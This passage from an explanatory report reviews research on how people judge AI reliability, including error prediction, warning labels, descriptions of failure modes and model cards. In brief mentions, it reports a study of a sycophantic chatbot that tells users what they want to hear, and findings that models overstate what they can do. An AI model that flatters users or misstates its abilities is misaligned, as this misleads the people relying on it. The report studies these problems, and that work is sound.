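The score also doesn't account for how many errors a model makes. When errors carry 99 times the weight, it depends almost entirely on how much people doubted the model on the questions it got wrong. On those questions, people would have given either model a little over a 60 percent chance of being right. GPT-4 got fewer questions wrong, so a careful user might still encounter fewer errors with it. The safer conclusion is that people were no better at foreseeing GPT-4's failures than those of a much weaker model. That is still a problem for anyone who hopes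 the public will learn where AI works by using it.

All eight models date from 2023 or earlier, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with current ones. The findings about people may remain valid longer than the models' scores, since the respondents were judging an unnamed model. But Vafa and colleagues expect people's generalizations to change as they get to know the technology.

*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), a later laboratory study, summarizes the work as finding that people predict other people well from one task to another but predict language models poorly. The evidence for that contrast is thin because it comes from a side experiment on high school chemistry and one kind of logic puzzle, in which only 15 people supplied the human answers. The contrast is also consistent with an earlier experiment, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023),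 which found that people expect an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they are not.

### Using human difficulty as a guide

People may make these mistakes because they judge AI as they would judge a person. Someone who can solve hard equations can nearly always add, so a failure at addition is alarming. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this habit human projection and tested it with 414 multiple-choice problems from international school mathematics tests. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT got 82 percent right, compared with 67 percent for adults recruited online. It missed about a fifth of the problems whether people found them easy or hard.

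The researchers paid 911 people to predict ChatGPT's performance accurately. The average prediction was 80 percent, almost exactly right. But people gave it about a 90 percent chance of solving the easiest problems and a 65 percent chance of solving the hardest, which was too high for the easy problems and too low for the hard ones. A poll that asked only how good ChatGPT is at mathematics would have missed these errors.

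Participants also saw ChatGPT's result on one problem and then revised their prediction for another. Their expectations rose more after a success on a hard problem than on an easy one, and fell more after a failure on an easy problem than on a hard one. The problem's difficulty mattered about half as much after a failure as after a success.

In another experiment, participants made 60 choices between a person and an AI, learning each time whether their pick had succeeded. The AI was right 66 percent of the time on both easy and hard problems, while people were right 78 percent of the time on the easy ones and 23 percent on the hard ones. The best policy was to give the AI only the hard problems. After 60 rounds with the two types clearly labeled, only 55 percent of participants had settled on this policy when the AI had a name and a humanlike manner, compared with 73 percent when the researchers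 presented it as a plain black box.

Underusing the AI led to fewer correct answers here than overusing it. With ten problems of each type, the best policy gets 14.4 right on average, compared with 13.2 for giving every problem to the AI and 10.1 for giving every problem to people.

Dreyfuss and Raux found a similar loss of trust outside the laboratory, with a chatbot called Dewey that answers questions about pregnancy and child-rearing. Dewey is mostly accurate but sometimes misreads a question. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, an answer about where to install the seat and an answer about brands of baby food are both useless, but the first is a mistake a person might make. The researchers showed about 900 current or expecting parents either reasonable errors like the first or strange ones like the second. All were real Dewey errors, and other parents had rated the two kinds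 equally useless. Afterward, 49 percent of those who saw the reasonable errors chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39 percent of those who saw the strange ones. Few in either group went on to use the chatbot (3.3 and 1.3 percent, respectively).

In a well-known error, ChatGPT could not count the letter *r* in "strawberry", even though it passed a business school course in operations management. Because a child can count letters, the failure looked like proof that the technology had no real ability. Anyone who still believes this will badly underestimate AI systems that now help to settle open problems in mathematics.

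### An experiment in which easy errors mattered little

If people assume that AI finds the same tasks hard as humans do, its errors on easy tasks should put them off more than its errors on hard ones. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) expected this in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*. In an experiment at Microsoft Research, 577 American adults watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, from a simple chain of three boxes to larger ones with forks. Depending on the group, the tool failed on one, three or five of either the simplest or the most complex diagrams.

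Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid it and used the tool. This method gives people a reason to bid what a try is worth to them.

The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. People bid only slightly less after errors on easy diagrams (23 cents) than after errors on hard ones (25 cents), a gap small enough to be chance. The experiment cannot rule out a small effect of difficulty, because its margin of error allows for a difference of about 3 cents, half the drop between one error and five.

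The bids are also surprisingly low. Someone who had seen the tool succeed nine times out of ten and expected the same again would value a try at 45 cents, and someone who had seen it succeed five times out of ten would value it at 25 cents. Actual bids dropped by only 6 cents, not 20, although participants had seen a summary of the results before bidding. Some of the shortfall is reasonable, because participants had to write their own instructions to the tool and may have doubted their skill, or may have disliked gambling. Still, the group with the most reliable tool seems to have undervalued it.

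### Reconciling the experiments

The results conflict less than they appear to. Anthis and colleagues also asked participants before and after how well they expected AI to perform for them, and errors on easy tasks lowered those expectations more than errors on hard ones. Failures on easy tasks therefore lowered expectations in both studies. In the Microsoft study, the change was too weak to show up in the bids, which fits Dreyfuss and Raux's finding that failures had a smaller effect than successes.

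But a gap between belief and behavior cannot be the whole explanation, because strange errors did put parents off using Dewey. Anthis and colleagues suggest that it matters both whether a system's pattern of errors matches what the user expected and how clearly the user can see that pattern. The pattern was easy to see in their experiment because the diagrams appeared in order of difficulty and the failures were grouped at one end. Participants could therefore learn that the tool was bad at simple diagrams and good at complex ones. Similarly, people rely on calculators, which are nothing like a human mind, because everyone knows what they do. The parents had no such pattern to help them judge an answer about car seats from one about baby food.

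This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly. The researchers propose an experiment in which errors depend on something hard to notice, such as an unusual character in a label. Many of Dreyfuss and Raux's participants missed the best policy after 60 rounds with color-coded problems, which counts against a simple version of the explanation.

Familiarity with AI may also matter. Among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, seeing five errors on easy tasks led to clearly lower bids than seeing five on hard tasks. People who read or watch more about AI showed no such difference. Anthis and colleagues found this by searching through subgroups after the fact, so the result needs to be replicated. If it holds up, people who follow AI news may already have learned to expect uneven performance.

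The pattern of errors is usually hard to see outside the laboratory, as Gans assumes in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*. A leaflet could make it somewhat clearer, and the Microsoft result gives some reason to hope that people will accept a strange pattern once they know what it is.

### How people think chatbots work

People also draw conclusions about an AI system from how they think it works. A language model builds its answer piece by piece, choosing each piece from a range of likely continuations. But in a poll by the Searchlight Institute, 45 percent of Americans thought that a tool like ChatGPT looks up an exact answer in a database, and another 21 percent thought that it follows a script of prewritten responses. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) cites user studies that found the same confusion between generating text and searching for it.

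Believing that an AI system looks up its answers in a database would lead to particular mistakes. A lookup would return the same answer every time, so someone who believes this has no reason to ask twice or worry about how they word a question. They would take an error to be a faulty entry that the company could correct permanently. They would also find a detailed answer on an obscure subject reassuring, since the system must have found it somewhere. These are deductions from the belief. No one has interviewed the 45 percent to learn whether they reason this way, and some may have just picked the nearest option.

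They are also partly right, because many chatbots now search the web or a company's files before answering. Lin notes more generally that a model and the product built around it can behave quite differently. Telling people that chatbots do not look things up would therefore be false for many products. It would be more useful to tell them that even after searching, a chatbot writes the answer itself and can get it wrong.

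Lin also lists as misconceptions the ideas that language models only repeat their training data and that they either think like humans or understand nothing. Lin, an expert, drew the list largely from slogans and published arguments. It is a good source of hypotheses about what the public believes, but the radon team found that experts' hypotheses about this miss some of the public's beliefs.

Using AI does not seem to correct people's misunderstandings of it. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 59 percent of 5,154 American adults surveyed in the summer of 2026 said they understood the basics of how AI works. Asked whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, they got an average of 48 percent right, about the same as random guessing if "accurate" and "inaccurate" were the only possible answers. Among daily users, 82 percent said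 they understood the basics, but their average was 49 percent. The survey cannot show that using AI caused the extra confidence, since confident people may be quicker to start using it.

The same respondents paid close attention to stakes. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision on hiring, loans, parole or priority for a medical procedure, and around half did not want it used in those decisions at all. The percentages don't show how much of this reluctance comes from doubt about accuracy and how much from wanting a person to be accountable.

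Readers of a sentence about "the reliability of AI" will be thinking of different technologies. For *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), Pew Research Center asked people an open question about the first technology that comes to mind when they think of AI. Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29 percent, while 8 percent mentioned robots or science fiction and 7 percent mentioned images and videos.

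### Judging a single answer

People who see an AI system's answer can judge it by its explanation as well as by their general picture of AI. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how much the explanation helps. In their experiments, 301 participants read answers from three models and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the probability that the model had assigned to its answer, which participants never saw.

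The comparison measures discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, by how often a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50 percent. The models' internal probabilities scored about 75 to 78 percent, and people reading the models' ordinary explanations scored 59 or 60. Very little of the information in the internal probabilities about which answers to doubt reached readers. "There's a disconnect between what LLMs know and what people think they know", Steyvers told UC Irvine (2025) when the work appeared in a journal.

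Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy, most clearly on multiple-choice questions. This finding warrants some caution because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models were right only 50 to 63 percent of the time. A participant with a fair idea of how the models did on ordinary questions would have seemed to overestimate them here.

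People trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare answer, but the extra length did not help them spot errors. The researchers also had the models write versions that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and people adjusted their confidence accordingly. In the cases where the wording reflected the model's internal probability, people's confidence matched the accuracy of the answers more closely, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

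Even so, the participants' own answers did not improve. Few of them knew the subjects, so they could not come up with a better answer even when they knew the AI's was doubtful. Outside the experiment they could have checked elsewhere, as the plumber could check the tax agency's website, so the warning would probably be more useful.

The models in this study are also old, but later work suggests that the problem persists. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes a realistic case in which a system is wrong 25 percent of the time. Cutting that error rate to 5 percent by withholding low-confidence answers would mean discarding more than half of the correct answers. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that models were overconfident about which tasks they could complete and stayed overconfident after repeated failures,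 though some, especially Anthropic's Claude models, improved a good deal with experience. Telling readers how confident a model is would help them only to the extent that its confidence matches its actual performance.

### How much of the expert-lay comparison exists

Researchers in Germany came closest to comparing experts and the public directly when they surveyed 1,110 members of the public and 119 AI experts. The experts saw less risk and more benefit in AI than the public did, but the researchers did not ask how often a system succeeds at a given task. A parent and a computer scientist could agree that an AI tutor gets one answer in 50 wrong and still disagree about whether that risk is acceptable for a child, so a gap in these ratings doesn't show which facts either group is missing.

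Experts have better evidence about AI reliability than they had about many older hazards. Researchers can measure success rates directly instead of asking specialists for their opinions, and they have done so for many tasks. But they lack an agreed expert model of a particular decision.

The evidence about the public is patchier. Lin cites focus groups on how people think chatbots work, and Pew asked a single open-ended question about what comes to mind. Neither follows a person through a decision, such as whether to act on a chatbot's answer about a tax bill. The Searchlight and Rutgers surveys measure how common beliefs are, but only beliefs about how AI works in general.

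Dreyfuss and Raux come closest to a full comparison because they measured both people's predictions and actual performance on the same problems, but they covered only one subject and one chatbot, which is now more than three years old. A modern version could ask a thousand people to predict how often a current system succeeds at 20 everyday tasks with known success rates, and to say how sure they are of each prediction. The results would show where the public expects too much or too little, so a writer would know which numbers to put in a leaflet.

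Researchers running such a survey would still need to watch people use AI, because people may misjudge when they rely on it. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), almost nobody said they would use AI to find another word for "enjoy", yet 54 percent of participants given the task did so. More than 21 percent used it to work out what day comes two days after Monday.

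## What changes when people are told how good a system is

Most people hear about an AI system from an advertisement, a ranking or a colleague before they use it. Anyone trying to correct the public's misjudgments has to add another message, and messages about AI do not always have the effect their writers expect. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) tested one of the most common kinds of message, a page of scores.

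### A page of scores

The researchers gave each of 162 people in the US one of six models to work with: a weak, a middling or a strong model from either OpenAI's GPT family or Anthropic's Claude family. Before starting, participants saw a page with a model's name, its scores from 1 to 4 on reasoning, speed and creativity, and a comparison with the others in its family. A third of the participants saw the page for the model they were about to use, another third saw the page for a better model, and the rest saw the page for a worse one. Someone might, for example, read about GPT-5 and then unknowingly work with GPT-3.5.

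All participants did three tasks with the model: recreating a picture, writing to an employer about a sales job, and making up funny phrases from sets of letters. They rated the model before and after the tasks, and GPT-5 graded their work. Their first ratings followed the description of the model on the page they were shown.

| What the page did | Usefulness and ease of use, before (1–5) | Intelligence, before (1–7) |
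|---|---|---|
| Overstated the model | 4.21 | 5.46 |
| Matched it | 4.05 | 5.33 |
| Understated it | 3.96 | 4.79 |

After the three tasks, people who had read an overstated page lowered their ratings and people who had read an understated one raised theirs, but the first group's ratings were still higher. That group was using worse models on average, because the weakest models could only be oversold and the strongest only undersold. Morabito and colleagues do not give the size of the remaining difference in their main results, and it may be small. They also measured it within a single session, so it could disappear after a week of use.

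Each step up in the actual model, from weak to middling or from middling to strong, raised the grade of people's work by 0.44 standard deviations, while the effect of the page describing the model was small enough to be due to chance. On the letters task, however, people who read a page that overstated the model's ability sent more and shorter messages and submitted phrases much closer to the model's own wording.

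The researchers also looked at why some people changed their ratings more than others. The quality of a participant's work had almost no correlation with the change in their ratings of the model's usefulness (−0.01) or intelligence (0.11). The changes correlated much more strongly with whether the model had met the participant's expectations (0.47 and 0.50) and with how much confidence they had gained in working with it (0.47 and 0.36). Morabito and colleagues conclude that people's ratings still reflect how a model was pitched to them, even after they have used it.

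That goes a little too far. Someone who expected good work and got it has no reason to change their rating, so the quality of the work alone should not predict the change very well. The grades were also noisy, which could hide a modest link between quality and the change in ratings. Human graders agreed with one another only weakly (the average correlation was about 0.3), and GPT-5 agreed with them about as weakly. But the results are a good reason not to treat users' satisfaction as a measure of reliability.

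These results also do not show that descriptions are harmless. Participants had to use the model they were given, and their opinion of it did not affect whether it produced a letter or a phrase. Outside the experiment, expectations influence whether people use a system at all and whether they check its answers. As Morabito and colleagues point out, in studies where people choose whether to take an AI's advice, a change in trust leads almost automatically to a change in results.

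The scores on the page were general, so readers could use them only to raise or lower their opinion of the model as a whole. A job applicant could not learn from a 3 for reasoning how often the model writes a letter that an employer would answer. The reasoning and creativity scores came from each model's rank on LMArena, a website where users vote on models' answers, so they only showed how it compared with other models. The best model available could still fail at half of what someone needs. The page failed the second question of the communication standard because it gave no task, success rate, conditions or consequences of error.

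### Less trust or better judgment

A message can lower trust without helping people tell good answers from bad ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance, defines appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong, and a user accepts 90 percent of each. A general warning might cut acceptance to 60 percent for both right and wrong answers. A more useful message would leave the user accepting 90 percent of the right answers but only 30 percent of the wrong ones.

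| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 72 | 18 | 20% |
| Message that lowers trust | 48 | 12 | 20% |
| Message that improves discrimination | 72 | 6 | 8% |

The general warning prevents six errors but loses 24 right answers. If a right answer is worth $1, the warning is worthwhile only if a wrong one costs more than $4. But then the user would do even better by rejecting every answer, so the general warning is never the best policy in this example.

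The most common warnings may not lower trust much. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), participants who read AI-generated information with a disclaimer about possible errors still rated their trust in it above the midpoint of the scale. One participant took the disclaimer as a sign that the AI was aware of its limitations, and became more confident in the information.

Warning people about a particular weakness changes their opinion of a system more than telling them only that it is an AI. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people talked to a sycophantic chatbot, one that tends to tell users what they want to hear. A banner that disclosed only that they were talking to an AI did not change their opinion of it. Banners that named the sycophancy lowered trust by less than a fifth of a standard deviation and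 had little effect on how far the chatbot's advice swayed people. Participants may have been unable to tell which remarks were flattery, even when they knew that the chatbot flattered its users.

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) found that warning people about political bias made ChatGPT less persuasive. In the study, 2,144 Americans had a short conversation with ChatGPT about an economic belief they held that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. The researchers instructed ChatGPT to argue for the economists' view while remaining truthful. Before the conversation, some participants saw a blank screen and others read that AI has biases that laboratories try to correct. Two more groups read that ChatGPT's training data favored sources aligned with the party they opposed. The stronger version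 of this warning included a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 with the blank screen, by 0.93 with the milder warning, and by 0.86 with the strongest. The strongest warning therefore made persuasion 28 percent weaker than the blank screen did. The share of people who completely reversed their view dropped from 34 to 22 percent. The strongest warning also reduced trust in chatbots in general and support for politicians using AI to gather information on policy.

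This experiment cannot show whether the warning improved discrimination, because ChatGPT always argued for the experts' position. The researchers measured only the first column of the table, where the warning cut persuasion by 28 percent. To fill in the second column, they would have needed another group in which ChatGPT argued for something false. If the warning had cut persuasion by 28 percent in that group too, it would only have lowered trust, whereas a larger cut, such as 60 percent, would have meant that it made people better at judging when to believe ChatGPT.

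In the transcripts, people who had read the strongest warning wrote more and argued more, and did not simply dismiss what ChatGPT told them. This could be careful scrutiny, which would catch more bad arguments than good ones. DiGiuseppe and Robison think it looks more like people defending their party's side, which wouldn't help them separate bad arguments from good ones. The warning also gave readers no way to work out which claims the alleged bias had affected.

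### Telling people where a system fails

A writer who knows where a system fails can describe those cases. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) had 225 people each do one of three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, labeling satellite images or identifying birds. One group worked alone, another saw an AI's answers, and a third saw the answers and descriptions of where the AI was weak. The descriptions were short statements, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance", shown beside the items they applied to.

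The AI was simulated, so the researchers could decide exactly where it failed. It got 19 of 20 ordinary items right, two of five items of one difficult type, and one of five of another. Both groups with the AI had been told that it was 90 percent accurate, but it got 22 of the 30 items right. Participants without descriptions were therefore in much the same position as the office manager who buys a system based on its benchmark score.

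On the reviews and the birds, people who saw the descriptions did better than people working alone. They did not do better on the satellite images, where people already got about 90 percent right without help. Their overall accuracy was not reliably higher on any of the three tasks than that of people who saw the AI's answers without descriptions. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

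Descriptions that disclosed the AI's weaknesses did not make people rely on it less where it was usually right, and people seemed to rely on it a little more there. On ordinary hotel reviews, the AI without descriptions raised people's accuracy by about 14 percentage points over unaided work, and the AI with descriptions raised it by about 21, though the difference between the two could be chance.

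Where the AI was usually wrong, the descriptions clearly helped with only one of the six difficult types, two similar woodpeckers. People working alone could tell these birds apart, but people who saw only the AI's answers were misled by them, and adding the descriptions corrected this. The descriptions made no difference on the difficult reviews. A review is either genuine or fake, so anyone who knew that the AI was right 20 percent of the time could have been right 80 percent of the time by giving the opposite answer. Participants evidently did not do this, which suggests that a leaflet should explain how to use an error rate as well as state it.

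The descriptions had no detectable effect on how much people trusted the AI, how helpful they found it, or whether they wanted to use it again. In the sycophancy experiment, people's opinions changed but their behavior mostly did not. A writer who tests messages by asking readers how much they trust AI could therefore choose the wrong message.

Later work helps explain why the benefits are so uneven. An earlier experiment taught people where GPT-3.5 tended to fail on exam questions, but they gave no more right answers with its help than before. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) suspected that counting right answers was the wrong measure, because someone may rightly decide not to use the AI and still not know the answer. They repeated the experiment with 20 people and asked each person whether they would use the AI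 for a given question. After the teaching, 18 of the 20 were better at anticipating when it would fail.

This evidence is encouraging but weak, because the participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends, they saw the same questions before and after, and there was no untaught comparison group. Their accuracy at anticipating failures rose from 13 to 87 percent on questions about global facts, but fell from 64 to 12 percent on moral scenarios. Stringham and colleagues found that people had applied the descriptions to questions they did not really fit. The descriptions should therefore use categories that readers can recognize, which can only be confirmed by testing them on readers.

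Even a well-written description covers only some of a system's errors. Stringham and colleagues counted a type of school mathematics problem as worth warning about if the model got at least a third of such problems wrong. GPT-3.5 had five such types, which accounted for 38 percent of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11 percent, so a user who avoided that type would still have no warning of the other 89 percent. Part of this drop is expected, since a better model will have fewer types above any fixed threshold. But it also suggests that as systems improve, more of their remaining errors may be too scattered to describe. Current systems still have some weaknesses that are easy to describe, such as the poor record of OpenAI's agents at writing the code that runs the company's finished models.

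When errors are scattered, helping people judge each answer may work better. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several additions to an AI's advice. Questions that prompted people to think about the advice made them more likely to follow it when it was right and less likely when it was wrong. Showing how certain the AI was also helped. But people who were shown the AI's past performance still tended to follow its advice when it was wrong, so publishing a track record may not be enough on its own.

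Explaining how chatbots work may also improve people's judgment. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed people a video under five minutes long that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. The machine video explained how a model generates text. In the second of two experiments, 604 people then answered factual questions with help from a chatbot whose answers sometimes contradicted themselves.

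People agreed with the chatbot about 75 percent of the time whichever video they had seen. But those who had seen the machine video agreed with only 57 percent of the self-contradictory answers, compared with 62 percent across all groups, and agreed slightly more often than others with the consistent ones. Being more selective did not make them more accurate, because the researchers had made half of the self-contradictory answers correct. In ordinary use, a contradiction is probably a better sign of error. This gives some support for correcting the common belief that chatbots look up their answers in a database, though the effect was small and the experiment measured it only minutes after the video.

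### Sentences such as "AI can write code"

Most of what the public reads about AI is ordinary prose without error rates. Critics often object to saying that a model "thinks" or "decides", because such humanlike wording might make systems seem more capable than they are. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this by editing seven or eight pages of real articles into versions with and without such language. Their 815 participants answered questions about AI before and after reading.

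The wording made little or no difference on 12 of 13 measures. The exception was a question about whether AI will be as good as human teachers in 10 to 20 years. Its results were inconclusive overall, with weak evidence of an effect for articles about language models. The same question about doctors showed no such effect. A separate set of articles about the dangers of AI did change views of its impact on society and of whether safety tests work, so a single reading can change opinions if the content is strong enough. None of the questions were about how well a current system does a particular task, so the experiment has limited bearing on reliability. It also tested descriptions of AI, whereas in Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment the AI itself had a name and a humanlike manner, and people got worse at choosing when to use it.

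Leaving out how much or how often is probably a more serious fault. A generic is a statement about a whole category without a word such as "some" or "most". In *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026), 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees read conclusions from medicine and psychology, such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". They rated how widely each one applied, on a five-point scale from only the people studied to all people. Laypeople's ratings of the generics were about a third of a point broader than psychologists' and about half a point broader than biomedical researchers'. Scientists may therefore write a generic with exceptions in mind that their readers don't think of.

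If the same holds for technology, which the researchers did not test, "AI can write code" will mislead in a similar way. It leaves out which systems, what kind of code and how often they succeed. The word "can" adds to the problem because it applies equally to a system that has succeeded once and one that never fails. An engineer may write the sentence thinking of short programs that a colleague will review, and a legislator may read it as covering the software that pays benefits. Negative generics carry the same risk. "AI can't count" fairly described one chatbot's trouble with the word "strawberry", but readers could easily apply it to every system and every kind of arithmetic.

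Adding "might" is a weak remedy because, as Peters and colleagues found, readers interpret hedged statements more narrowly but also find them less credible. One participant remarked that a "might" conclusion "doesn't need any study at all". Putting the finding in the past tense narrowed readers' interpretation by about a third of a point and made the finding very slightly more credible. A better sentence would therefore be: "Between August and October 2026, OpenAI's agents, working without help, succeeded at an estimated 25 percent of the tasks in which staff asked them to write code for running its models." The dates matter because one participant thought the past tense could imply that a treatment no longer works. With AI, readers also need to know that the success rate may have risen since.

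A chatbot may drop the qualifications from a careful claim when summarizing it. When Peters and colleagues asked how best to report a finding, only 6 percent of people chose the bare generic, but ChatGPT-5 chose it 52 percent of the time, often explaining that it was clearer for non-experts. Earlier research they cite found that language models replaced qualified claims with generics when summarizing scientific texts. An official who asks a chatbot for the main points of a report on AI could get back "AI can write code", even if its writers avoided that phrase.

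## Model cards and the people who can use them

Claims about AI lose their qualifications partly because ordinary prose has no fixed place for them. A form does, so readers can see from a blank space that something is missing. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed such a form for machine learning models, which are programs that learn a task from examples. Developers would publish a model card of one or two pages with each model. The researchers, most of whom worked at Google, compared the card to the datasheets that electronics companies supply with components. They based its list of unsuitable uses on the warning labels on food and toys.

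Model cards were meant to prevent failures that users had been discovering for themselves. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face recognition systems could not detect her face. She and other researchers then showed that such systems made disproportionately many errors on darker-skinned women. The documentation for these systems, where it existed, gave buyers very little warning.

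### What goes on a card

The template has nine sections. As an example, the researchers filled it in for a program that detects whether the person in a photograph is smiling.

| Section | What the developer fills in | Smile detector's card |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Who built it, when, which version | Researchers at Google and the University of Toronto, 2018, version 1 |
| Intended use | Purposes, users and unsuitable uses | Cartoon smiles, finding smiling photos, describing pictures to blind people; not for judging emotion |
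| Factors | What might change performance | Age and gender tested; race, skin type, camera and lighting also relevant |
| Metrics | How the developer measured errors, and why that way | Four error rates |
| Evaluation data | The examples used for testing | Photographs of celebrities |
| Training data | The examples the model learned from | Other photographs from the same collection |
| Quantitative analyses | Results, broken down by factor | Error rates by age, by gender and by both together |
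| Ethical considerations | Possible harms and who might suffer them | The people shown are public figures |
| Caveats and recommendations | Anything else a user should know | No results by race or skin type, a known source of errors |

The quantitative analyses are the most demanding part of a model card for a developer. Mitchell and colleagues want separate results for different groups of people, types of equipment and surroundings, and for combinations of groups. Suppose a detector misjudges 2 percent of younger men, 18 percent of older men, 18 percent of younger women and 2 percent of older women, with equal numbers of each. Its error rate is 10 percent for men, for women, for the young and for the old. A card with only those four figures would make the detector look fair, although it misjudges older men nine times as often as younger men. Mitchell and colleagues compare this problem to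 a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The judges saw no discrimination against Black women because the company employed many women and many Black people, but the women were white secretaries and the Black employees were men in the factories.

Developers who try to meet this demand soon run short of test data. With 1,000 test photographs and an error rate of 10 percent, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points. Splitting the photographs by gender, two age bands, six skin types from a scale used by dermatologists, and good or bad light makes 48 groups of about 21 photographs each, and the margin for each group grows to about 13 points. A developer can solve this only by collecting many more examples of rare combinations. Mitchell and colleagues ask for confidence intervals, which at least show readers which figures are too uncertain to use.

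"Model Cards for Model Reporting" lists seven kinds of reader. Most build, adapt or buy software, but the list also includes policymakers, who could learn from a card how a system might fail in ways that affect people, and the people affected, who could use the card to seek a remedy.

### What a reader learns from the example

The card reports four error rates for the smile detector, two for missed smiles and two for false detections, and they ranged from 4 to 14 percent. One is the false negative rate, the share of smiling people whose smiles the detector misses. Another is the false discovery rate, the share of its "smiling" labels that are wrong. The detector missed men's smiles more often than women's, and when it labeled an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than for any other group.

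This is useful to someone building a photo album of happy moments. The album will include a few frowning older men and miss some smiling ones, but those errors do little harm. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that the detector suits uses where finding a smile matters more than establishing that there isn't one, and that it may be a bad choice for a diverse audience.

A headteacher who wants to use a camera to find out whether pupils enjoy their lessons could learn from one line near the top of the card, without knowing any statistics, that the detector is unsuitable for judging emotion because the people who labeled the photographs went by how faces looked. But a parent who objects to the camera would find nothing written about what happens to a child whom the detector gets wrong, and would need to know what a false discovery rate is to understand the charts.

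"Model Cards for Model Reporting" notes that people running a surveillance system want few misses, while the people being watched want few false alarms. It advises developers to publish every error rate and explain which one they tried hardest to reduce. An official could then tell from the card whose interests the developer had put first.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" also gives the example of a program that scores online comments for toxicity. The first version did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the fifth did much better. A moderator who had learned the first version's weaknesses would be wrong about the fifth, so a developer has to revise the card with every release. The test sentences came from templates, which made the comparison between groups fair, but they covered only a narrow range of comments.

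Mitchell and colleagues wrote that the quality of a model card depends on the integrity of the person who fills it in. They doubted that anyone could standardize the format enough to prevent misleading cards, and they also recommended outside audits. They named the different groups who would read the cards, but left the study of how those groups interpret them for later.

### What developers fill in

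The best evidence about model cards in practice comes from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined the 74,970 models on the site in October 2022. Only 32,111 had a card, but those models accounted for about 90 percent of downloads. The researchers used keywords to detect which sections each card contained.

| Section | All cards | 100 most downloaded models |
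|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers mostly described how they had made their models. Few described how well the models worked or where they failed, which is what someone deciding whether to rely on a model would want to know. The share of cards that filled in a given section was falling over time, except for the training and environmental sections.

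Liang and colleagues sorted the sentences in the evaluation sections by topic and found performance results in 26.9 percent of the sections. Since 15.4 percent of cards had an evaluation section, about 4 percent of all cards reported results. The true share may be higher, because sorting sentences could miss a table of scores. The reported results were usually totals for a whole test set, without the breakdown by group that Mitchell and colleagues had asked for.

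Among the 100 most popular models, 89 percent of limitations sections contained a disclaimer, such as a statement that the model was "not intended for production". Such disclaimers may protect the developer, but readers cannot learn from them how often the model fails or on which tasks.

The researchers then ran an experiment in which one of them, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had short ones or none, spending about 40 minutes on each. They compared downloads in the three weeks before and after, and subtracted the change for 92 similar models whose cards they had not edited. The new cards brought a moderate increase in weekly downloads.

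This suggests that developers notice cards, and that 40 minutes' work is worthwhile for a company. It is weak evidence that cards help people choose well. An accurate card should discourage people from downloading a model that does their task badly, so a good card could lower downloads. A long card may also raise downloads simply by making the model look well maintained. Downloads are therefore a poor guide to quality, as were the satisfaction ratings in Morabito and colleagues' experiment.

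The count is also four years old and predates ChatGPT. Later work has focused more on whether the template still fits than on whether developers fill it in. *EvalCards* (2025) points out that the template was designed for models that did one thing, before general-purpose models existed, and that it has no dedicated section for safety tests. Intended use is easy to state for a smile detector, but a chatbot has an endless list of uses. Its performance may also vary most with the task, which was fixed when Mitchell and colleagues listed groups, cameras and lighting as factors that affect performance. Companies with the largest models now publish much longer reports called system cards.

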